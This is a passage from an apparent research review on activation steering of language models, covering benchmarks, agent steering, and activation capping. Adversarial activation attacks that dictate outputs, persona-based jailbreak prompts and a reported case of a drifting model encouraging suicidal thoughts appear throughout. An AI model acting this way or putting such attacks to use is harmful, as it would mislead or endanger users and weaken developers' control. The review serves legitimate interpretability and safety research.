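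Their full method, AUSteer, compares each number across pairs of good and bad answers. If a number is higher for the good answer in 90 of 100 pairs, it gets a score of 0.9, and during steering the method multiplies it by 1 + 0.9α. If it is lower in 90 of 100 pairs, the factor is 1 − 0.9α. AUSteer changes at most 100 numbers, whereas steering a whole residual stream changes 3,584 or 4,096 in these models. Average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tasks was:

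| Model | Unsteered (%) | Best earlier method (%) | Better version of AUSteer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.0 | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.8 | 83.2 |

The method beats earlier ones by only about two points, but they change far more numbers. The choice of which numbers to change also matters. On Gemma, steering randomly chosen numbers gave 79.1% accuracy, less than a point above no steering. Higher accuracy counts as a shift but not as control in Zhang's sense.

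In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for neurons that are enough to keep an output the same when the prompt changes. They use Gemma-2-2B with a tool that replaces parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret, which they call neurons. They record the neurons on many edited versions of a prompt, then fix one neuron at a time at a high value. They keep a neuron if fixing it makes the original output more stable, and they stop once the output stays the same for at least 90% of the edits. For the sentiment of film reviews, an average of 1.5 neurons was enough, and the output stayed the same for 92% of the edits.

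The 92% mostly reflects the stopping rule, so the 1.5 is the informative figure. When the researchers instead fixed the three neurons that a standard attribution method ranked highest, the output survived only 46% of the edits, and with ten neurons it survived 31%. Evidently, fixing neurons that contribute strongly to an output does not always preserve it.

These interventions are sparse but strong. Yu and colleagues fix each neuron at 6.5 times the highest value they recorded for it. If that value is 1, the change is at least 5.5 and its energy at least 30, whereas raising the neuron from zero to its recorded maximum has an energy of 1. The interventions also preserve an output the model already gives, which is probably easier than producing a different one.

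### The cost of dictating long outputs

All these experiments control a word or a short answer. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) measures how the required intervention grows with the output's length. Fort adds a vector to the activation of each of the first few tokens in the prompt, directly after the layer that turns tokens into vectors. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the model's most likely continuation matches a target sequence of random tokens. The experiments, published at ICLR 2025, cover models with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights.

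For a model with 1.4 billion weights, Pythia-1.4B, the results were:

| Token positions altered | Output tokens dictated | Output tokens per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 124 |
| 2 | 262 | 131 |
| 3 | 403 | 134 |
| 4 | 511 | 128 |
| 8 | 910 | 114 |

The number of output tokens grows almost in proportion to the number of altered positions. Fort writes this as

t = κa,

where a is the number of positions, t the number of tokens and κ a constant for each model. The constant ranges from 24 for a Pythia model with 70 million weights to 128 for the 1.4-billion one. It is 105 for the 2.8-billion model, so larger models are not always easier to dictate to.

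"Dictated" overstates the result. Fort sets t at the length for which the model gets half of the target tokens right, and he gives the model the correct earlier tokens when scoring each one. If the model generated the text on its own, a wrong token would become part of its input and could cause more errors. Exact control of a whole passage therefore works only for somewhat shorter targets than the table suggests.

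Counting bits explains the straight line. Each altered position in Pythia-1.4B gives the experimenter 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so picking 128 tokens takes about 2,000 bits. The experimenter therefore supplies roughly 16 bits for every bit of output. This ratio stays between 15 and 25 across the Pythia models and is 49 for Phi-1, the most resistant model in the study.

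The limit on how many tokens a change can dictate applies to the total across all the prompts on which it must work. When Fort required a single change at one position to produce eight different targets after eight prompts, the change could dictate only about 17 tokens for each, or 134 in total. The distance between the altered position and the output matters less. In the 70-million-parameter model, placing up to 100 unrelated tokens between them made no difference, and the effect weakened slowly beyond that.

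Replacing tokens in the prompt gives much less control over the output than altering internal states. In the same small model, Fort needed to replace about eight tokens to control one output token, though his search was greedy and may have missed better prompts. Altering the internal state at one position had as much effect as replacing about 200 tokens.

At 128 tokens per position, controlling a 500-token answer word for word would take about four positions, and a 10,000-token task would take about 78. The number of positions needed grows in proportion to the length of the output. This estimate assumes that the linear relationship holds well beyond the roughly 1,000 tokens that Fort tested.

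Dictation is also the most demanding kind of control. Five hundred random tokens contain about 7,800 bits of information, whereas a choice among eight destinations contains three. An experimenter who only wants to change the destination can leave the wording to the model, as in the maze experiments, where one edited activation was often enough. Fort's law gives how much editing is needed when the model contributes nothing.

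His interventions change only a few positions at the start of the prompt, although every later token can attend to those positions. In one illustration, he changes 25 of the 1,024 numbers at the first token of "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =", and the model continues with "turtle". The listed changes have a total energy of about 315. That number is hard to interpret without the length of the original vector, but the training objective does not limit the size of the changes.

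### Too weak, too strong or successful

The practical problem with ordinary steering vectors, which are not fitted to a single prompt, is choosing a strength that works. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, studied this by building ASTEER, a collection of 1.4 million steered answers. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion weights towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using vectors from differences of means at 45 strengths and vectors from probes at 18.

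A language model labelled each answer as a success if it expressed the concept and still responded sensibly to the prompt, as too weakly steered if it lacked the concept, and as too strongly steered if it was incoherent. For example, if the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the concept is using emojis, an ordinary definition is too weakly steered, a definition with emojis is a success, and a definition that breaks down into a row of emojis is too strongly steered. Human annotators largely agreed with these labels on a sample of 600 answers.

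Overall success rates ranged from 10.7% for probe vectors on Qwen3-1.7B to 23.2% for probe vectors on Gemma-2-2B. As the strength increased, answers moved from too weak to too strong, and the share of successes rose and then fell, as the theories of steering strength predict. The best range of strengths differed greatly between concepts. Some concepts worked only within a narrow range, while others worked over a wide one. The choice of prompt made less difference than the choice of concept.

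The success rates average over all the strengths, including many that have little chance of working for a given concept. They show that a strength picked at random from the range will usually fail, not that about 80% of requests cannot be steered. Fan and colleagues also excluded cases in which the model already expressed the concept without steering, which lowers the rates but makes them a better measure of steering's effect.

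Surface features were the hardest to steer. Success rates were between 7% and 15% for features such as writing in capitals or using emojis, and between 13% and 30% for broader concepts such as asking a clarifying question or adopting a persona.

Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the first six tokens of the answer. They ran the same tokens through the model with and without steering, measured how the activations differed at several layers, and trained a classifier on these measurements. For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier scored about 0.8 on concepts it had seen and 0.72 on new ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The first two tokens accounted for over 75% of its predictive power. The direction of the shift in activations was more informative than its size.

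The classifier reduces how much text the model must write to find a good dose. Trying only the 20 strengths it ranked highest found about 98% as many successes as trying all 45, and the model wrote only about 11% as many tokens. For a longer task, the same approach could let an experimenter abandon a bad dose after a few words. But the vector was active at every token of these answers, so the early signs predict the effect of sustained steering, and applying the vector only once might have a different effect.

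### Why some concepts do not respond

A weak effect can have causes other than too low a dose. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) finds that some concepts hardly respond to steering at any layer. The study uses tasks with a one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and an existing technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's output step, normally used only at the last layer, to the internal vector at an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would pick if it stopped there. Billa measures accessibility as the share of prompts for which this token is the right answer.

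This leads to three cases:

- If even a small trained network cannot recover the answer from the activations at a layer, the information is not there yet, and Billa expects no steering method to work at that layer.
- If the trained network can recover the answer but the logit lens cannot, the information is present in a form that the output step does not read. Difference-of-means vectors fail here, although other methods might work.
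- If the logit lens finds the answer, difference-of-means vectors usually work.

In a test of geography questions on Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens found 28% of the answers at its best layer, while the trained network found all of them there. In a related test, a simple probe classified the activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

Across 24 pairs of answers in five models, the highest accessibility at any layer predicted the strength of the steering effect, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. These correlations are partly trivial, because concepts with zero accessibility almost always have zero effect. Among concepts with nonzero accessibility, Billa reports a correlation of at least 0.84 on three of the models but only about 0.5 on the other two.

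Two exceptions failed in other ways. For odd and even numbers, one set of prompts had an accessibility of 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003. The steering vector did not point to the right word, as the output step ranked "odd" 13,440th among the tokens the vector favoured. For gender, the vector did point to "she", but the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4, which left less room for improvement, and steering added only 0.012. Billa does not give the percentage of failures of each type, but does count the concepts that respond at all. In the Pythia family, this number rose from 5 of 23 in a model with 160 million weights to 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion, levelling off after 2.8 billion.

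Steering nearly always worked best at late layers. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, Billa changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" by adding a vector for "Paris" at layer 22, but adding it at layer 13 had no effect. These results may be a poor guide to steering longer behaviour, because little computation remains after a late layer, so the vector mainly changes the next word. Similarly, editing the last channels of the Sokoban agent changed one move but did not change its plan. Refusal differed from these factual tasks, and Billa could steer it from the middle of a small Llama model.

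### Steering compared with prompting

Anyone who can steer a model can usually also ask it for the behaviour they want. Until recently, researchers tested each steering method on its own set of behaviours, which made it hard to compare steering with asking. In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced AxBench as a common test. According to their paper's subtitle, "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". The concepts in AxBench come from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, and many are so narrow that Fan and colleagues judged them unsuitable for ordinary prompts.

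*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies the same behaviour at three levels of detail. In one example, the first level is enthusiasm, the second is enthusiasm expressed through celebratory emphasis, and the third is use of the word "hooray". A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 4, for how well it expresses the requested behaviour, how well it follows the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

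These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the benchmark's three subjects (language features, sentiment and personality):

| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

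For the general aim, steering was as good as prompting on this model. On Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, prompts with examples already scored higher than the better vector at this level, by about 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively. For exact wording, the difference-of-means vector was almost useless on all three models, while prompting remained reliable.

Much of this collapse seems to come from the way researchers usually compute the vector, rather than from activation steering in general. RePS also adds a single vector, and it scored 1.92 on the same task. RePS trains its vector on pairs of answers, while difference of means only averages activations. Fort's results also show that altered activations can produce exact words if someone optimises them for that purpose.

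Xu and colleagues used a small validation set to choose one steering strength for each concept. The best strength also varies somewhat between prompts, so choosing it for each prompt might narrow the gap with prompting. But prompting requires no access to the model's internals and no search for the right strength. A user who wants a single answer with a certain tone or wording currently has little reason to prefer a steering vector. Steering is easier to justify when the model does not follow instructions, or when a researcher wants to test what an internal direction does.

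### Prompts that move the wrong way

Most of the scores so far are averages, which can hide opposite effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues did the early work on this problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), Becker, Chu and Lao credit them with showing that steering vectors are unreliable even on prompts like those that produced the vector. Becker and colleagues also use Tan and colleagues' propensity curve, which plots the change in a model's preference between two answers against the steering strength. They call cases where the preference moves away from the intended answer, as it does on some prompts, anti-steerable.

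Suppose adding a vector to a model's internal state raises the score by 2 on seven prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other three. The average rises by 1.1, which looks like a moderate success. If the responses are linear, doubling the vector's strength doubles the average gain to 2.2, but it also doubles the drop on the three prompts to 2, because the vector itself is wrong for them.

An intervention can produce exactly the right average change while making no progress by a stricter measure. If two prompts each need a rise of 1, and the push raises one by 2 and the other by 0, the change is correct on average, but the remaining distance by Zhang's measure is 1, the same as without a push. Similarly, in the sentiment task, Coverage-Driver with averaged directions and everything frozen recovered 94% of the requested change in the mean score, averaged over eight runs. It did not reach the target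 in any run because individual prompts ended far from their own targets.

Averaging the curves from different runs can also make a strong but unpredictable effect look weak, because opposite changes cancel. In Zhang's dose tests on science and technology questions, averaged directions made the score rise steadily in four of the eight runs and fall steadily in the other four.

Becker and colleagues choose the steering strength separately for each prompt, to reduce the number of prompts for which steering moves the model's preference the wrong way. They use the similarity between the prompt's activations and the steering vector to decide which strengths are plausible, then sample several of them and measure the effect of each. On one of their datasets, the preference moved in the intended direction for 72.6% of prompts. They report that this is 30.6 percentage points higher than with the method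 of Panickssery and colleagues, which implies a figure of 42% for the older method.

The paper's headline figures call for caution because it reports 89% in one place as an accuracy and in another as a gain over earlier methods. Its method also tries several steering strengths on each prompt, which gives it more chances to succeed than using one fixed strength would. Even by the paper's own account, steering improved the preference on just over 77% of prompts and had no effect or the opposite effect on the rest.

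## Experiments on reasoning chains and agents

Each step in a chain of reasoning or a long task done with tools depends on earlier ones, so a brief change to a model's internal state may redirect all the work that follows. For example, if the change makes the model start a maths problem with a different method, every later line builds on that method. But the model still has access to the original problem at every step, and at any step it may return to the method it would have used without the change.

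### One-off and sustained pushes over many steps

A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a push puts every run on a new course, and at each later step a run on that course has a 5% chance of returning to the old one. After a one-off push, the share of runs still on the new course after 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Now suppose the experimenter keeps pushing, and the push wins back 20% of the strayed runs at each step. If p is the share on the new course, then

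next p = 0.95p + 0.2(1 − p).

The share stops changing when losses equal gains, so 0.05p = 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8.

| Steps after the first push | One-off push | Sustained push |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% |
| 50 | 8% | 80% |

The 80% figure is the share of runs on the new course at a given moment. Only 36% of runs with a sustained push stay on it for all 20 steps, the same share as with a one-off push. A short lapse may be harmless in an essay, but an agent can do damage in a single step, for example by deleting a file.

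Pushing less often reduces both the drawbacks and the effect. If the experimenter pushes only at every fifth step, and each push still returns 20% of the strayed runs to the new course, the share of runs on that course eventually fluctuates between 42% and 51%.

The model's weakest assumption is that the probability of returning never changes. If runs could return only during the first five steps, 77% of them would never return after a one-off push. The Sokoban agent behaved somewhat like this, since it often solved the rest of a level by itself after a single corrected decision. The effect of a brief push therefore depends on when a network's decision stops changing.

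### When a reasoning model settles on a move

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in gpt-oss-20b, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model moves through a 9×9 grid drawn in text to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, it is shown the whole grid and told whether it holds the key, but it gets no record of its earlier moves. It then reasons for a median of 1,480 tokens and outputs one of four directions.

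To track the model's preference, the researchers cut off the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced an answer at each point, and recorded the probabilities of the four moves. Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the model's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. They define the commitment point as the earliest measurement after which the preferred move never changes. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning, and a median of 524 tokens of reasoning followed it.

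Every decision has a commitment point by this definition, even if the preference wavers at random, so how often the preference changes is more informative. The preferred move changed between consecutive measurements, typically 20 tokens apart, 13.3% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 1.9% of the time in the last tenth. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference switched later in 8.9% of cases.

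These changes of preference are spontaneous, not recoveries from a push. If recoveries follow the same pattern, a push that persists through the first half of the reasoning has a good chance of lasting to the end. The decision might also be harder to change late in the reasoning.

### Redirecting the move with text and with edits

Okcu and colleagues first tried to redirect the model with text. They combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. When they then forced the model to answer, it assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that belonged to the prompt. The results were similar whether they transplanted the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

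The researchers added one sentence to the model's reasoning, claiming that the model's current second choice was the correct move. When the move the model would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, the model's top choice switched to the suggested move every time. At 0.95 or higher, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. However, the researchers forced an answer straight after the added sentence, so the model couldn't reconsider. The suggestion might have had less effect if the reasoning had continued.

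They then edited activations at up to the last 12 tokens before the forced answer. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of the same length. Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the whole state at those tokens, at the best layer, produced it in 20.8% of cases.

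A small network trained on the same activations could predict how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on the length of the reasoning.

There are several reasons why researchers may be able to read information from activations without being able to control behaviour by editing them:

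- A readout can pick up any pattern that accompanies a decision, including one that no later computation uses. A fuel gauge is readable in this sense, but moving its needle does not fill the tank.
- The model may have the same information elsewhere. In this experiment the forced answer could draw on the grid and on all the earlier reasoning, while the edit covered 12 tokens at most. The limited success of even the full replacement suggests that much of what determines the move lies outside the edited activations.
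- The direction that best predicts a property can differ from the direction that changes it. Billa's steering vectors, for example, had no effect at early layers where a probe could classify the activations almost perfectly.

The readout in this study predicted how decided the model was, whereas the edits were meant to change which move it made. The readout's success is therefore only weak evidence that the activations contain a usable direction for "left" or "up".

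Okcu and colleagues add that they had no steering direction already known to work in this model. Without one, a failed edit could mean that the activations at this site do not control the move, or that the vectors were poorly chosen. They conclude only that the edits they tested did not reliably control the move. Each test also covered only one move, so the study does not show whether an edit could redirect the agent's whole route.

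A false cheese location redirected the mouse in the maze, but changing what an agent represents about its surroundings may not always change its actions. In three cases, gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still walked into the wall. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and the accuracy of its answers to six questions about its situation changed only 14 times across those changes.

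The paper measures this mismatch as the belief–action gap:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made.

Both expectations use the agent's beliefs about its state. The researchers estimate these beliefs with probes and estimate the values from the agent's own choices. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to bring the agent's moves closer to its estimated beliefs and preferences without making its beliefs about the grid more accurate. The size of the gap is uncertain because the value model predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it.

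### Moving a vector from chat to an agent

Experimenters usually choose a steering strength in ordinary chat. When the same model acts as an agent, it also receives tool descriptions, formatting rules and the results of its earlier actions, which may change the steering vector's effect. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared chat and agent settings over a range of strengths. The agent alternated between reasoning and calling dummy tools, and the vector stayed on throughout (a sustained intervention).

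For each setting Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve and found its midpoint, the strength at which the vector has half of its full effect. The results for vectors that induce a trait were:

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in the agent | Agent as share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

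The units of strength differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across them. Using Gemma's chat setting in an agent would apply about 1.6 times the necessary strength and might make the text incoherent. Doing the same with Llama would give a weaker effect than intended.

The evidence that the required strength rose in Llama is much weaker than the evidence that it fell in Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B. The increase of 1.01 has a 95% interval of 0.78 to 1.27, but a stricter analysis that excludes strengths where the measurements become unreliable gives an interval of −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. Among the models with reliable curves, Llama is also the only one in which the required strength rose.

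*Present but Rescaled* (2026), an earlier version of Pinto's work, summarised each comparison with one ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same steering strength. The ratios ranged from 0.43 to 2.00, so steering seemed to have a stronger effect in agents than in chat for some models and a weaker effect for others. The new paper replaces the earlier one and shows that this ratio depends heavily on the steering strength used.

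To see why, imagine two S-shaped curves with the same shape and the same maximum, but with midpoints of 10 in chat and 6 in the agent:

| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 50% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 88% | 1.8 |
| 16 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 |

The ratio changes with strength even though the two curves stay the same. It makes the agent look far more responsive at low strength, and it hides the difference at high strength because both curves are near their maximum.

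Pinto's real curves also differ somewhat in shape, which makes the ratio even less reliable. It ranged from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama, so each model appeared to amplify steering at one strength and weaken it at another. The Llama ratio was 1.00 at one strength, and the Qwen ratio was 1.04 at another. Judging by those two values, steering would seem to transfer almost unchanged in both models, although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

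Midpoints can also be misleading. The fitted curves for a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, suggested that the required strength had more than doubled, from 16.7 to 37.1. But the agent's responses were almost entirely incoherent at the highest strength, which distorted the fit. Pinto excluded the result because a simpler estimate from the same data showed a decrease instead.

Nobody can yet predict how the required strength will shift in a new model. One explanation for the shift is that the same push is larger relative to the agent's activations, which were 9% to 14% shorter than in chat in the five comparisons Pinto checked. That would lower the required strength in every model, so it cannot explain the Llama result. Before testing Gemma, Pinto predicted that the required strength would rise, but it fell. The practical advice is to test a range of strengths in the agent itself. An autonomous AI research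 system ran the experiments under Pinto's direction, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

### Vectors from an agent's past attempts

Some researchers have used steering to make agents better at their tasks. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compute steering vectors from an agent's earlier successes and failures. If the agent has only failed at a task, they contrast its useful steps with steps in which it repeated a command or triggered an error message. For a new task, they look up the most similar past tasks, combine the contrasts from those tasks into one vector, and add it at every generation step.

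They tested the method on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, as success rates for ALFWorld and average rewards for the others:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.6 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 11.7 | 30.6 |
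| Written workflows | 62.7 | 48.9 | 29.6 | 10.4 | 37.9 |
| Fixed contrastive vector | 47.0 | 20.7 | 9.2 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| Fixed mean-difference vector | 49.3 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 8.7 | 31.9 |
| Task-specific vector | 56.7 | 48.2 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Task-specific vector and workflows | 66.4 | 53.9 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 41.9 |

Steering alone raised the average by 5.7 points, three quarters of which came from ALFWorld. Written workflows, which describe successful procedures in the prompt, did slightly better, as they did on average for the two smaller models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Using both gave the best average for every model, 1.8 to 4.0 points above workflows alone, so the vectors seem to add something that the text does not.

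The fixed contrastive vector greatly lowered scores on two of the four benchmarks. It changes the model's internal state in the same way for every task, and in a long task an unsuitable change interferes at every step. The task-specific vectors did not lower any of Qwen3-8B's scores, which suggests that the choice of direction matters a great deal when the intervention is sustained.

### One push before each response

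*REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steers far less often. It adds a vector at one layer and one token position immediately before each of the agent's responses, and the agent then writes the response without further steering.

To obtain the vector, they collect a stronger model's successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and run the text of these attempts through the weaker model. For each response, they compute

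r = (state at its start + state at its end)/2 − state just before it.

Du and colleagues match similar moments from a success and a failure, subtract the failure's r from the success's r, and average the differences. One measure they use for matching comes from the Jacobian lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that estimates which words an internal state makes likely later on. REVEAL uses the lens only to select examples, so its results do not show whether editing what the lens reveals would redirect reasoning.

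The intervention is very small, but it is repeated. Du and colleagues scale the vector to length 1 and multiply it by 0.5, so each push has an energy of 0.25. Qwen3.6-27B needed about 14 rounds per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, for a total energy of about 3.5. By comparison, the edit to a single activation in the maze network had an energy of roughly 30 at every step, although energies in different networks are not strictly comparable.

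These are the numbers of Terminal-Bench tasks that each agent solved:

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| Written advice on using feedback | 31 | 13 | 6 |
| Vector without matched moments | 32 | 22 | 6 |
| REVEAL | 35 | 23 | 9 |

REVEAL raised accuracy by 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points over the unsteered models on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Qwen fine-tuned on the same 124 recorded attempts solved 32 Terminal-Bench tasks, three fewer than with REVEAL.

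With only 89 tasks and random sampling, chance could easily produce a difference of five tasks. Chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern, because the improvement appeared in all three models and on both benchmarks. But it could plausibly explain the advantage over the simpler vector, which was between one and three tasks on Terminal-Bench.

A more serious problem is that Du and colleagues built the vectors from attempts at tasks in the same benchmarks and set no tasks aside for testing, so the vectors may contain information about those particular tasks. The main comparison also lacks a random vector of the same length, which would be a valuable control when the push is this weak.

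The change in how Qwen worked was more striking than the change in its score. With REVEAL, it read 144,000 tokens per task instead of 595,000, wrote 7,000 instead of 15,000, and took 14 rounds instead of 23. If this result holds on new tasks, it would show that a weak push at a few positions can change the course of a long task. REVEAL repeats the push before every response, so the experiment can't show how long the effect of a single push would last.

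### Pushing at uncertain steps of reasoning

Steering only when the model's next step is uncertain also keeps an intervention small. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematical reasoning in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*. They divide the reasoning into steps at blank lines and measure the entropy of the next-token probabilities at the start of each step, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They steer only when the entropy exceeds the 80th percentile from a calibration set, so about four fifths of the steps would go unsteered if new problems resembled that set.

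Zhang and colleagues build the vectors from 200 problems, generating 32 possible next steps at each uncertain point. A language model judges which steps make progress towards a solution. The researchers subtract the average activation of the unhelpful steps from the activation of each helpful one, and group the resulting directions by the state of the reasoning at that point. On a new problem, the method finds the group closest to the model's current state, picks one of its vectors at random, and adds it at every token of the next step. Each vector has length 1, and its strength equals the entropy's percentile, such as 0.9 for the 90th.

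The average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, one attempt (%) | Qwen3-8B, four attempts (%) | Qwen3-14B, one attempt (%) | Qwen3-14B, four attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 67.6 | 75.2 | 70.6 | 78.6 |
| LED, the best earlier method | 69.7 | 79.0 | 72.5 | 81.3 |
| Progress-guided steering | 71.0 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 84.4 |

The four-attempt score counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct, so a user would still need a way to recognise the correct answer. Steering improved this score more than the one-attempt score, probably in part because picking vectors at random makes the attempts more varied. The method also beat the three other baselines in the paper, including one that varied the prompts and one that raised the sampling temperature at uncertain tokens.

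Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered most. Performance fell most when they stopped matching the vector to the current state of the reasoning, which reduced the four-attempt score by up to 5% of its value. Fixed vectors also performed poorly in Zhao and colleagues' agents. A direction that helps a model set up an equation may be useless when the model has to check a result.

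All three methods push a model towards success at its assigned task, which its training and prompt already favour. If the model starts to revert to its earlier behaviour, that behaviour is also directed at finding the answer. If an experimenter wanted to push the agent towards a different task, the prompt would work against the push, and these experiments do not show how strong or sustained the push would have to be.

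### Keeping a persona stable in long conversations

Developers may also want to prevent a model's behaviour from changing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how chatbots lose their usual character over a conversation. They had three models play several hundred roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and recorded the activations. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average when it plays other roles. A high value along this axis means the model is close to its normal character.

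Other language models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four kinds of subject. All three chatbots stayed close to their normal character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened without anyone trying to make them misbehave.

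The most recent user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. The drift may therefore continue mainly because users keep sending similar messages. If so, a single push along the axis would probably fade once the conversation changed, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

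Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum value for the activation along the axis. At each chosen layer,

h becomes h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the current value is 3, the rule adds 2 units of v. If the value is 7, it changes nothing. The size of the push therefore depends on the current activations, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount every time.

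The intervention is still fairly extensive. It covers 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and it checks every token. Lu and colleagues set the minimum close to the average value for normal Assistant responses, so capping probably also acts often in ordinary conversations.

They tested it on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to elicit harmful answers. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that the method can have a strong effect with few side effects, at least on the abilities they measured. Control is still far from complete, because the prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models without capping, and a 60% reduction would leave about 26% to 35%.

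The evidence for long conversations is weaker because it comes from individual case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress talked to Llama 3.3 70B, which moved away from its normal character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, the model's responses were less harmful. But the replay kept the user's original messages, even though a real user would have reacted to the changed replies. A stronger test would let both sides respond freely over many conversations and compare capping with an ordinary steering vector and a written reminder to stay in character.

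## Self-directed systems and resistance to steering

Activation capping corrects a model's behaviour from outside. Many systems also correct themselves, and writers on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, have long argued that this limits what an outsider can make them do. If a language model corrects itself, a steering vector has to overcome those corrections as well as the model's ordinary behaviour. A thermostat is a simple example that shows exactly what self-correction prevents.

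### What a thermostat resists

Suppose that a room's temperature T is the sum of the heat from its heater and the heat q from outside, all measured in degrees. The thermostat sets the heater's output to K(S − T), where S is the setpoint and K is the strength of the correction. So T = K(S − T) + q, and solving for T gives

T = (K·S + q)/(1 + K).

With K at 0 there is no regulation, and ten units of outside heat raise the temperature by 10 degrees. With K at 9, the same heat raises it by only 1 degree, because the heater's output falls by 9 units. With K still at 9, raising the setpoint by 10 degrees raises the temperature by 9. Regulation therefore counteracts a direct push on the temperature but not a change of setpoint. Changing the setpoint works only through regulation, so it has no effect when K is 0.

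There are several ways to make the room 9 degrees warmer when K is 9:

| Point of intervention | Change needed | Change squared |
|---|---|---|
| Outside heat | 90 | 8,100 |
| Setpoint | 10 | 100 |
| Thermometer (made to read too low) | 10 | 100 |

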